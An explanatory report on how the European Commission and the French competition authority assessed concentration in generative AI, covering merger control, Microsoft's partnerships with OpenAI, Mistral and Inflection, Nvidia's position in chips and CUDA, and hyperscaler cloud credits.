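# The European Commission and the French competition authority on concentration in generative AI

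## The two authorities, their legal powers and the supply chain of generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in answer to a request. It became a mass-market product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The models behind these products need a lot of computing power and money, which a few large technology companies already had. In 2024 the European Commission and the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, each examined whether those companies were likely to gain control of the new sector as well.

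A company can be large, or even dominant, without breaking European competition law. The law gives authorities powers over specific things, such as mergers or agreements between rivals, and what an authority can do about AI depends on which of those powers applies.

### The Commission and the Autorité

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union. Its Directorate-General for Competition (DG Competition) has the main responsibility for enforcing the competition rules in the EU treaty, a task the Commission shares with the national authorities of the member states.

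The Autorité de la concurrence is one of those national authorities. It acts on behalf of the French state but takes no orders from the government, according to its *Missions* page. Investigators under a General Rapporteur prepare its cases, and a separate board of 17 members decides them. The members are drawn from the higher courts or chosen for their knowledge of economics. The Autorité took its present form in 2008, when it also took over merger review from the economy minister. In 2024 it imposed €1.4 billion in fines and examined a record 295 mergers, according to Djamdji and Nielson (2025) in *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*.

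The type of case determines how the two bodies divide the work. Both can enforce the treaty's bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires a national authority that pursues an abuse under national law to apply the EU ban too, if that ban covers the abuse. The authority must inform the Commission when it begins a formal investigation, and it loses competence over the case if the Commission opens its own proceedings. The Autorité can therefore pursue a large American company under EU law, but the Commission can always take over the case.

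Powers over mergers are divided more strictly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) gives the Commission sole charge of deals where the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds and, in principle, leaves smaller deals to the member states. The Commission can refer cases to national authorities, and they can refer cases to the Commission. Turnover thresholds suit AI poorly, because a start-up may be worth billions before it sells much.

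### Four legal instruments

Merger control applies before a deal takes effect. The companies notify the Commission of the deal and wait for its decision. The Commission assesses whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition", and may clear it, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. In September 2023, for example, it prohibited the travel platform Booking from buying eTraveli, a seller of flights. In *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024), the DG Competition officials Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori cite that decision as a precedent for AI, because the Commission looked at how customers' inertia and links between products could strengthen a whole group of services. The paper gives their own views and does not bind the Commission.

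EU merger control applies only to a "concentration", which means a lasting change in who controls a business. Control is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, through shares, contracts or other means. A company can therefore invest billions in another without falling under merger control. The Commission applied this test when it reached its preliminary conclusion that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

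Under Articles 101 and 102 of the treaty, by contrast, the authority looks at what companies have already done. Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition. Two rival AI developers could infringe it by agreeing not to hire each other's engineers. Some restrictive agreements are still lawful because their benefits satisfy conditions in the treaty. This exception matters for partnerships that help a small company release a product it could not have built alone.

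Article 102 bans abuse of dominance, which is conduct by a firm with a dominant market position that unlawfully harms competition. The standard digital example is the *Google Shopping* case, in which Google gave its own price-comparison service a better place in its search results than competing services. The authority has to prove an infringement before it can fine the company or order it to stop. It can also close a case without finding an infringement if the company offers commitments that meet its concerns and the authority makes them binding. Such cases are slow, and a rival may have left the market before the decision, so the European Commission can also order interim measures when the damage would be serious and irreparable. On 9 June 2026, it announced such measures against Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants.

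The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets obligations in advance, so nobody has to show first that a given practice did harm. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a named service, such as a search engine, and the company must then follow a fixed list of obligations for that service. Kowalski and colleagues explain that an AI function that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service comes under the same obligations as the rest of the service. A company without a designation has no such obligations, however powerful it is in AI. Article 14 also lets the Commission get information from gatekeepers about the companies they acquire.

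Of the two authorities, only the Autorité has the last instrument, the opinion (*avis*). This is a study in which it analyses a market and makes recommendations but finds no one guilty of an infringement. It has been able to open such studies on its own initiative since 2009, and it told the OECD that it had done so four times in 2024. An opinion can lead to a change in the law, though this can take years. In 2012 the Autorité recommended gradually lifting car makers' monopoly in France on selling visible spare parts, such as windscreens and bumpers, to repairers. The Autorité's *Advisory powers* page records that parliament passed a law to that effect in 2021, and the first parts of the market opened in January 2023.

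An opinion is not binding, and a government can ignore it for years. But preparing one teaches investigators how a market works, which can help them in later cases. In its 2024 annual report, the Autorité de la concurrence credited its earlier study of online advertising with strengthening its position in several cases against Google. The Commission has a comparable power to investigate a whole sector, and can require companies to provide information and carry out inspections. Its 2024 consultation on AI was more limited and only invited anyone interested to submit views.

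### From chips to chatbots

A generative AI model goes through two phases, which place different demands on its developer. In training, a program repeatedly makes predictions about a very large body of data, compares them with the right answers and adjusts its internal numbers, or "weights", until its predictions are good enough. There may be hundreds of billions of weights. The result is a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. Adapting it to one use, such as legal questions, takes a shorter round of training on less data, known as fine-tuning.

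Inference is the use of the finished model. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question, computers run the model to produce the answer. A small model with few users may need only a handful of chips for this, while a large one with many users needs far more. The cost continues for as long as people use the model.

Both phases depend on the same supply chain, which the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) describes. It begins with chips, the most important of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were originally designed for displaying images and can do thousands of calculations in parallel. Nvidia led this market in 2024. It designs its GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Developers program them with Nvidia's software, CUDA. AMD and Intel sell competing chips, and several large technology companies have designed their own AI chips.

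The next part of the supply chain is computing power. A developer can build a data centre or apply for time on a public supercomputer such as Jean Zay in France, but most rent from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity over the internet. The largest, known as "hyperscalers", are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller providers include general ones, such as the French companies OVHcloud and Scaleway, and specialists such as CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips.

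The developers then train the models. Some are young companies that do little else, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French start-up Mistral AI. Others are divisions of Google or Meta. At the end of the chain, companies turn models into services such as chatbots, writing assistants in office software and phone features. Cloud providers have a second role here, because business customers often obtain models through a cloud provider's marketplace, an arrangement called model-as-a-service (MaaS). Google's marketplace offered more than 130 models in 2024, including Google's own.

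The table shows where some of the main companies stood in June 2024, going by the account of the Autorité de la concurrence.

| Company | AI chips | Cloud services | Models | Services for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini chatbot, search, office tools |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Phi, plus OpenAI's models | Copilot, Bing |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services | Titan | Alexa, Amazon Q |
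| Meta | MTIA | None for sale | Llama | Meta AI |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Partnerships with providers | Nemotron | – |
| OpenAI | – | – | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| Mistral AI | – | – | Mistral Large | Le Chat |

The Autorité counted only Alphabet and Microsoft as present along the entire supply chain, and placed Amazon among the companies present at some steps. Kowalski and colleagues group Google, Amazon and Microsoft together as integrated players. Their grouping seems more natural, because the Autorité itself described Amazon's chips, cloud, models and assistants. All three companies own a hyperscaler.

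### Why size and position matter

Developers rent the hardware for training because buying it would take a large sum before the model earned anything. One company told the Autorité that training a state-of-the-art model of about 70 billion weights took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks. Kowalski and colleagues cite reported prices of up to $30,000 or $40,000 for one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time. At those prices, buying the GPUs could have cost between $30 million and $80 million, not including salaries, data, electricity or failed attempts.

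It also produces economies of scale, meaning that the average cost falls as output grows. If a model costs €50 million to train, the training cost per user is €50 with one million users and 50 cents with 100 million. Unlike a start-up, a company that already has hundreds of millions of customers for its search engine or office software can spread the cost this way from the first day.

The effect is limited because every answer costs money to generate, whereas many older digital services can add a user at almost no cost. A bigger user base therefore does not drive the average cost towards zero. High running costs do not clearly help small developers, however, because a popular product then needs a rich backer. The move towards smaller models that run on a phone or laptop is more promising for them. If these models prove good enough for most purposes, scale will matter less.

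Vertical integration means that one company operates at successive steps of a supply chain. It is often harmless and can be efficient, because a company that designs its chips, data centres and models together may get more out of each. The worry is that the company could shut rivals out of a market, known as foreclosure, for example by denying them an input or a route to customers. Kowalski and colleagues give the example of a dominant company, active in both cloud services and AI models, that refuses competing developers access to its cloud.

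In 2024, Microsoft was both a supplier to Mistral AI and a competitor. It gave Mistral access to Azure's computing infrastructure and offered Mistral's models to Azure's customers, but it also sold its own models and OpenAI's to the same sort of customer. Mistral therefore relied on Microsoft for computing power and part of its sales while competing with models in which Microsoft had a larger stake. Anthropic was in a similar position with Amazon and Google, which had both invested in it, supplied it with chips and brought it customers, but also had their own models.

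A cloud company in this position can lose money by harming the developer. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that hosting the developer brings in €10 million of profit a year. Cutting the developer off would be profitable only if enough of its customers switched to the cloud company's own model to bring in more than that, which is unlikely if the developer can quickly rent the same capacity elsewhere. The danger is therefore greatest where changing cloud provider is difficult and the cloud company's own model is a close substitute for the developer's.

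A cloud company could also hold back a rival by subtler means than outright refusal. It could make the rival wait longer for scarce chips, charge it too much for computing power to match the price of the in-house model, or list its model far down the marketplace page. The Autorité de la concurrence warned that restricted access to chips or data could lead developers to release their models late or settle for less ambitious ones. Such conduct is hard to detect from outside because a model may be late or mediocre for many reasons. Article 102 applies only to dominant companies, and in June 2024 the Autorité still thought it premature to draw firm conclusions about who held market power.

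The two inquiries ran at nearly the same time. The Commission opened its call for contributions on 9 January 2024 and closed it on 11 March. The Autorité announced its own inquiry on 8 February, took comments until 22 March and held a hearing on 29 May. It issued its opinion on 28 June, the same day that DG Competition held a workshop on the responses it had received. The paper by Kowalski and colleagues followed in September.

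## When a partnership counts as a merger: Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection

The Commission first asks whether a deal has brought a lasting change of control, and then whether the companies' turnover exceeds the EU thresholds. The results can look odd, since the Commission treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up of about 70 people, as a concentration, but not Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

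### Control and turnover

Under Article 3 of the EU merger regulation (European Union, 2004), control requires only the "possibility" of decisive influence. An investor that could dictate a company's strategy therefore has control even if it has never tried to. Rights and contracts that would not give control separately can also do so in combination.

A minority shareholder normally lacks this power. Any rights it has that only protect its investment do not count as control. The Autorité de la concurrence, which applies the same definition under French law, looks for rights that go further, such as a veto over important decisions or the right to appoint certain executives. An investor can also have control in practice without such rights. For example, if it holds 35% of the shares and thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, it may win every vote because few of the others turn up. The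 Autorité also considers whether the investor is the only shareholder from the industry and whether it has an exclusive commercial contract with the company. In 1991 the Autorité's predecessor found that Gillette had decisive influence over the owner of the Wilkinson razor brand, even though it had no voting rights. Gillette held bonds convertible into shares and had agreements that let it influence the brand's commercial policy.

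In exceptional cases, a supplier can gain de facto control of a customer. An older Commission notice, which Lexploria reproduces, recognised this where the customer depended heavily enough on a long-term supply contract or on the supplier's credit, and the supplier also had a structural link to it, such as a shareholding. The *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008) replaced that notice and kept the rule. The rule could matter for AI, where a cloud provider is often both supplier and shareholder.

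If control has changed, the Commission checks whether the companies' turnover meets either of two sets of thresholds. If it does, the deal falls under EU merger control.

| Turnover | Main thresholds | Alternative thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All companies together, worldwide | Over €5 billion | Over €2.5 billion |
| Each of at least two companies, in the EU | Over €250 million | Over €100 million |
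| In each of at least three member states | No requirement | Over €100 million together, and over €25 million for each of at least two companies |

Neither set of turnover thresholds applies if every company involved earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The thresholds are based on sales in the previous financial year. Microsoft alone exceeds the worldwide thresholds, but the developer must also have sold more than €100 million in the EU.

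### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. By 2024 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and built OpenAI's models into its products, while OpenAI used Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft reportedly learned of this only a minute before the public did (Confino, 2024, *The European bureaucrat who sends a chill through Big Tech*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to leave, and helped negotiate Altman's return, which the board agreed to within days. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

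The episode is evidence both for and against Microsoft having decisive influence over OpenAI. Microsoft heard late that the board was removing OpenAI's chief executive, which would be unlikely if it had such influence. But the board then reversed its decision, as Microsoft had urged. OpenAI's employees had also pushed for this, and most of them threatened to resign, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from Microsoft. The Autorité thought the episode showed that some minority investors play a more decisive role than the word "partnership" suggests, and it quoted Nadella's remark about OpenAI: "We are below them, above them, around them."

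On 9 January 2024, the European Commission announced that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under the merger regulation (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). Microsoft replied that both companies remained independent and that the only recent change was its non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. The reply mattered legally as well as for public relations, because the merger test requires a *change* of control. In April, Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission would not open a formal investigation.

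Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner in charge of competition, confirmed this on 28 June in a speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. She said that a new investment agreement in January 2023 and Altman's dismissal and return had prompted the review. The Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Vestager considered such partnerships generally good for competition because they give small developers the computing power and other resources they need, but she warned that they must not become a disguise for control. She did not explain how the Commission had weighed the Azure contract or Microsoft's part in Altman's return, so its conclusion is hard to assess from outside.

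Microsoft welcomed the finding that it did not control OpenAI. But the Commission had not cleared the partnership, because it never assessed whether the deal harmed competition. Kowalski and colleagues wrote three months later that the Commission had "preliminarily concluded" that Microsoft had no lasting control, and was still scrutinizing the partnership closely. A new contract or new voting rights could therefore reopen the matter.

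Even a finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI might not have led to a review. If Microsoft had gained control in January 2023, the relevant turnover would have been OpenAI's sales in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and, according to the Autorité, earned most of its revenue after that. It would therefore almost certainly have missed the €100 million turnover threshold.

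German merger law also covers some forms of influence that fall short of control. In 2023, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI amounted to a merger, but it could not review the partnership because the deal's link to Germany was too weak.

In the same speech, Vestager moved the inquiry from merger control to antitrust law, which does not require one company to control the other. The Commission had sent formal questions to several large technology companies in March, including Microsoft and Google. It now sent more questions about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, to find out whether exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. Stolton (2024), in *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals*, noted that such questions can lead to a formal investigation and eventually to fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue. In September, Kowalski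 and colleagues still described the Commission as looking into such partnerships. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the exclusivity in January 2025, before the questions had led to a formal case.

### A small stake in Mistral

Microsoft announced its partnership with Mistral AI on 26 February 2024. A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that the €15 million investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Investors had recently valued Mistral at about $2 billion, so the money would buy less than 1% of the company. The deal also gave Mistral access to Azure's customers and, according to Data Center Dynamics, to Azure's supercomputers.

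The next day the Commission confirmed that it had received the agreement and would analyse it. Despite Fortune's headline, *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024), the Commission had only added the deal to its wider study of agreements between large technology companies and AI developers, and had not opened a merger case. Kowalski and colleagues later cited the deal as an example of a start-up obtaining computing power through a partnership, but made no finding on control.

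The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave a clearer answer. It can review a deal that gives the investor "material influence" over a company's commercial policy, which is a lower test than decisive influence. The CMA found that Microsoft did not have even that much influence over Mistral, as Fortune (2024) reported in May, so the deal is very unlikely to have met the EU test. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

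### Hiring a company's staff

Inflection was an American start-up with its own foundation model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection reportedly agreed not to take legal action over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued to exist.

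The European Commission (2024) nevertheless considered the deal a concentration. Under Article 3, a company can acquire control of part of a business by contract or "any other means", and a right to use its assets can confer control. The key assets were the people who could build the model and the right to use what they had already built. In the Commission's view, Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced that it would switch to an "AI studio" business. In effect, Inflection had left the market and its resources had gone to Microsoft, a competitor. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its staff and chatbot and continued to compete under its own management.

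The Inflection deal failed the second test because Inflection's turnover was too low for the EU thresholds, and Microsoft had not notified any member state of the deal. The one other route was Article 22 of the merger regulation, which lets member states ask the Commission to examine a smaller merger if it affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met these conditions and invited the member states to refer it, which seven did.

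On 3 September the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed that route by ruling in *Illumina* that a member state cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests, and the Commission had taken up the case at the request of member states whose own merger rules did not cover it. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), critics had called the Commission's use of Article 22 overreach, while the Commission had defended it as a way to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down.

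All seven member states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September, a day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) then called the deal a de facto takeover but declined jurisdiction because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *FCO Finds That Microsoft’s Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024).

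The CMA, in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, also treated the deal as a merger, but went on to examine its effects and found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition between the two companies. That decision concerned the United Kingdom, but it suggests that *Illumina* may not have harmed European consumers much in this case. The more serious problem is that the next such deal could involve a stronger competitor.

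Member states can partly close the gap by giving their authorities "call-in" powers, which allow them to review selected deals below the usual thresholds. Because an authority with these powers can review such a deal, it can also refer the deal to Brussels under *Illumina*. The law firm Bird & Bird counted eight EU countries with such powers, including Italy, Denmark and Sweden, and several others that were considering them. The Dutch authority, the ACM, asked for call-in powers after withdrawing its Inflection request, and the French Autorité followed in April 2025.

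Italy used this route in October 2024 to refer an AI deal, Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, to the Commission, which cleared it that December. Run:ai is an Israeli company whose software helps customers share out work among GPUs. The Commission's review of the EU merger guidelines, which began in May 2025, is less relevant because the guidelines explain how the Commission judges the effects of a deal that already falls under merger control. They cannot change the turnover thresholds.

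### The French analysis of minority investments

The Autorité devoted part of its June 2024 opinion to investments that give the investor no control over the company. It did not want to discourage these investments, which it described as essential to the AI sector because few other investors can pay for the computing power developers need. In return, the investor gets early access to new technology.

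The Autorité's first concern was that an investor may compete less hard against a company whose profits it shares. For example, an investor entitled to 30% of a rival's profits gets back €3 when a customer worth €10 in profit switches to that rival, so it has less reason to try to keep the customer. The investor may also stop developing its own models and use the rival's.

Other risks come from the investor's position as supplier or customer. It may prefer to buy from the developer it has invested in, which puts other developers at a disadvantage. An exclusive cloud contract can strengthen its position against other cloud providers. The investor may also learn competitors' secrets. One respondent said a cloud provider could find out through its partner how competing companies use the partner's models and what products they are planning. These risks can grow when one company invests in several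 competitors, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Mistral, or when several large companies invest in the same developer, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic.

The Autorité thought that existing law could deal with most of this. If an investor gains control and the deal exceeds the French thresholds, it can be fined up to 5% of its revenue for failing to notify the deal. An authority can also consider a minority stake while it reviews another merger. In 2022 the medical laboratory group Inovie wanted to buy a laboratory company in Guadeloupe and a minority stake in that company's only private competitor. The Autorité let Inovie buy the company after it promised not to hold shares in the competitor for ten years.

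Authorities can also try to challenge such partnerships under antitrust law. In its *Philip Morris* judgment of 1987, the Court of Justice accepted that a minority stake in a competitor can infringe the treaty if the investor uses it to influence the competitor's commercial conduct. In *Towercast* (2023), it allowed national authorities to examine a completed merger below the thresholds as a possible abuse of dominance. The Autorité extended that reasoning to anticompetitive agreements in May 2024, in a case about animal-waste processors, but dismissed the case. None of these precedents concerns a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI, so it is uncertain how far they would apply to one.

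An authority cannot use any of these powers on an agreement it does not know about. The Autorité therefore proposed changing the form gatekeepers use to report their acquisitions to the Commission under Article 14 of the DMA. A gatekeeper that reported a merger would also have to list its minority investments in the same sector as the target. This would need no new legislation, but it would reveal little, because a gatekeeper that made only minority investments would have no merger to report.

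A stricter version would amend Article 14 so that gatekeepers routinely reported such investments. To limit the paperwork, the Autorité suggested conditions like those in a plan the Commission published in 2014 and later shelved. That plan covered stakes of around 20% in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes from 5% if the investor also had, for example, a board seat or access to sensitive information. Microsoft's investment in Mistral would have fallen below even the 5% threshold. A useful disclosure rule for AI would probably have to cover cloud contracts as well as shares.

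### Dependence without control

Several companies told the Autorité that exclusive contracts make developers dependent on one cloud provider for both computing power and customers. To avoid upsetting that provider, a developer might drop a competing product or decide not to sign with another cloud company, even if nobody ordered it to. On this view, the control test does not cover the most important kind of influence in AI. The Commission's notices include a rule on economic dependence that could cover extreme cases, but the Commission reserves it for exceptional circumstances.

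Antitrust law, the usual answer to gaps in merger control, fills them only in part. The Commission turned to it when it moved from the question of control to the exclusivity clauses, and French law also bans the abuse of a company's economic dependence, even where the stronger party is not dominant. An authority can read an exclusivity clause and measure its effects, but when a developer holds back of its own accord, the supplier may have done nothing that an authority could prohibit. An antitrust case also comes too late to attach conditions to the original deal.

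Dependence can also change as a developer grows. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal, the chance to take on the work before anyone else. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft then held about 27% of the shares, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors, so the shareholding alone does not give Microsoft decisive influence. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

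## The French opinion on chips, cloud credits and access to computing power

By 2025 OpenAI was large enough to bargain with several suppliers of computing power. Most AI developers need the same chips and data centres but are too small to bargain in this way. The Autorité examined the position of these smaller developers in Opinion 24-A-05, while its investigators pursued a separate antitrust case against Nvidia.

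### How the Autorité prepared the opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence opened the inquiry on its own initiative and completed the opinion in less than five months. About 40 companies and other parties answered its public consultation, along with 10 associations. Investigators also interviewed suppliers, customers, government departments and foreign competition authorities. At the hearing in May, the board heard Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the economy ministry's enterprise department and France Digitale, an association of French start-ups and investors. Nvidia is not on the list of those heard, although several of the opinion's concerns are about it.

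Much of the evidence is testimony from companies in the market, most of which the Autorité quoted anonymously. These companies know the sector firsthand, but some may compete with or buy from the firms they complained about.

The Autorité did not rule on whether any practice was lawful. It also lacked the information to define the relevant markets by working out which products customers treat as substitutes. An authority normally has to do this before it can show that a company is dominant. The Autorité nevertheless wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models. This is an impression from a market study, and investigators would still have to prove it in an antitrust case.

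The Autorité's inquiry focused on how companies build models and mostly left aside the services people use, a subject closer to its 2026 opinion on AI agents. The Autorité also assumed that the technology would stay broadly the same, so a new kind of model would need a new analysis.

### Why computing power is a barrier

Ordinary processors are too slow to train a foundation model. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that development would take 1,000 times longer without GPUs. Training also requires much more computation than it used to. According to Stanford University figures in the opinion, training Google's Gemini Ultra (2023) took nearly seven million times as much computation as training its original Transformer model (2017), whose design most text models still use.

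Few generative AI developers can afford to buy the chips they need. Buying 2,000 leading GPUs could cost up to €80 million, whereas renting them for four weeks would cost about €4 million, assuming a price of €3 per GPU per hour. An owner also has to pay for space, electricity and cooling, and the chips may soon be out of date. Apart from the cloud companies, the Autorité named only Meta and Samsung as examples of firms with enough computing power of their own.

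Developers who rent chips avoid the purchase price, but they still have to find a provider with chips available. Demand had exceeded supply since 2023, and respondents described GPUs as hard to get.

The barrier is much lower for a company that only wants to adapt or run an existing model, and some large companies could do this by upgrading machines they already own. The Autorité was mainly concerned about who can train new foundation models.

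### The advantages of large buyers

A company that orders chips in bulk can negotiate a lower price and earlier delivery. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which the French press estimated would cost about $9 billion. That is roughly €24,000 each, well below the €30,000 to €40,000 that one respondent quoted. Both figures are estimates and may not cover the same equipment, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the discount.

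Even the largest buyers struggled to get enough GPUs, which is one reason Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips. They no longer have to wait for Nvidia's next product, they can adapt the chips to their own models and data centres, and at their scale this may cost less in the long run. The Autorité de la concurrence noted, however, that they seemed reluctant to sell these chips outside their own clouds. A start-up that wants to avoid Nvidia by using Google's chips therefore has to become a Google Cloud customer, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on another powerful supplier that may also sell competing models.

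### Nvidia, CUDA and CoreWeave

Developers usually program GPUs through a library of ready-made functions for machine learning. The library passes the calculations to a lower layer of software, which distributes them across the chip. For Nvidia's GPUs, that layer is CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips.

AMD's ROCm is similar to Nvidia's CUDA, but a respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that developers of large language models hardly used it. To switch to AMD, a developer may have to rewrite any code that calls CUDA directly, then retest everything for errors and speed. There are also fewer experienced engineers to hire and fewer tools to choose from. Most new tools appear for CUDA first because most developers use it, which gives other developers a reason to choose Nvidia too.

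The Autorité reported concern that CUDA was the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that had become essential for AI. The concern is slightly circular, since Nvidia makes both the software and those GPUs. A company may lawfully write good software for its own chips, even if customers then find it hard to switch. To prove an abuse, an authority would have to show further conduct, such as using the software to keep competing chips out.

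Some companies were already working on alternatives. Google's chips run with its TensorFlow software, OpenAI had developed an open-source programming tool called Triton, and a group that included Google and Intel was planning software for chips from several manufacturers. Most of this work came from companies with large engineering teams.

France Digitale made the most specific complaints. In an April 2024 study based on interviews with about 40 companies, it warned that a supplier in Nvidia's position might fix prices, restrict supply, impose unfair contract terms or discriminate between customers. The Autorité repeated these as risks but gave no example of a customer who had been affected.

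The association also objected to Nvidia's links with specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested. It said a preferred partnership with Nvidia let these firms offer GPUs at rates "80% more cost-effective" than those of general cloud providers. A medium-sized general provider cannot match such prices for long, and unlike a hyperscaler, it has no other large business to cover the losses.

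Developers benefit from cheap GPUs, and CoreWeave gives them an alternative to the hyperscalers. Whether there is a competition problem depends on why the price is low. A specialist may run its data centres more cheaply because it does only one thing. If Nvidia gives its partners better prices or earlier deliveries than other cloud companies of the same size, the competition concern is much stronger. The opinion does not contain the contracts or prices that would settle this.

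The issue persisted after the opinion. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (August 2026) described a risk of an antitrust suit against Nvidia over the financing it had arranged to help specialist cloud firms buy its chips.

### The antitrust case against Nvidia

The French case began before the inquiry into generative AI. In September 2023, investigators carried out a dawn raid in what the Autorité called only the "graphics cards sector". The raid came out of a wider inquiry into cloud computing. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that it later led to a separate case about Nvidia.

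On 1 July 2024, three days after the Autorité published its opinion, *Nvidia set to face French antitrust charges, sources say* (Foo, 2024) reported that the Autorité was about to charge Nvidia. Foo's sources also said that the European Commission was unlikely to expand its own preliminary review while the French were investigating. Two weeks later the Autorité's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed the investigation and told Patton that charges would follow "if the investigation is fruitful" (*French competition authority confirms investigation into Nvidia*, 2024).

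On 9 July 2026 the French competition authority's General Rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, told journalists that the investigation into Nvidia was nearing its end. According to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*, the investigators then had to choose between closing the case and issuing a statement of objections, which would formally set out the charges. Nvidia could reply to any charges before the board made a final decision. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

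By early December 2026 the Autorité had announced neither charges nor a decision to close the case. It publishes only some of its statements of objections, so it may have sent charges privately. On 3 December it announced a statement of objections in an unrelated case about alleged cartels in the software and equipment that pharmacies use for health-insurance cards (Autorité de la concurrence, *Fabrication et distribution de logiciels et matériels SESAM Vitale en milieu officinal*, 2026).

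Nvidia declined to comment when Foo asked about the expected charges. It had disclosed in a regulatory filing that authorities in France, the EU and China had asked for information about its graphics cards. When the press reported on a separate American investigation in September 2024, the company replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever product was best for them. PYMNTS noted in July 2026 that the Autorité had not made its specific allegations public, so that defence is hard to weigh against the French case.

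### How cloud credits help a start-up and then hold it

Cloud credits let a start-up train and release a model before it has any revenue, and without selling shares to pay for the computing power. They resemble the free trials that many industries offer, but they are far larger and last longer. The Autorité de la concurrence had already doubted in its 2023 study of the cloud sector that all providers could afford to match them. In 2024 it found that the hyperscalers were offering AI start-ups even more:

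- Google offered up to $350,000 over two years, which was $150,000 more than it gave other start-ups.
- Amazon offered up to $100,000 through its main start-up programme, and up to $300,000 more to start-ups that used its own AI chips.
- Microsoft offered up to $150,000.

An Amazon representative called one extension of the company's cloud credits a gift, made in the hope that "startups continue to choose AWS as their first stop". While the credits last, a start-up has little reason to compare prices. It stores its data with the provider and writes its software around the provider's tools. Some of those tools can build or fine-tune a model automatically, but the customer never gets the model and can run it only on that provider's machines. If the customer leaves, it must rebuild the model from scratch.

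Suppose a start-up uses the full $350,000 in Google cloud credits evenly over two years and will need the same amount of computing over the next two. A smaller provider sells equivalent services for 20% less but offers no credits. Microsoft charges the same as Google but offers $150,000 in credits, for which the start-up still qualifies. The credit amounts come from the opinion, and the other figures are assumptions.

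| Cost over the next two years | Stay with Google | Move to the smaller provider | Move to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | $350,000 | $280,000 | $350,000 |
| New credits | – | – | −$150,000 |
| Engineers' work to adapt the software | – | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Rebuilding a model that cannot be moved | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Fees for transferring data out | – | $16,000 | $16,000 |
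| **Total** | **$350,000** | **$386,000** | **$306,000** |

The start-up would not move to the smaller provider, even though its services are 20% cheaper, because the savings would take just over three years to cover the cost of moving. But it would gain by moving to Microsoft, because the new credits more than cover that cost. Credits can therefore increase competition between hyperscalers while making it harder for smaller providers to win customers from them.

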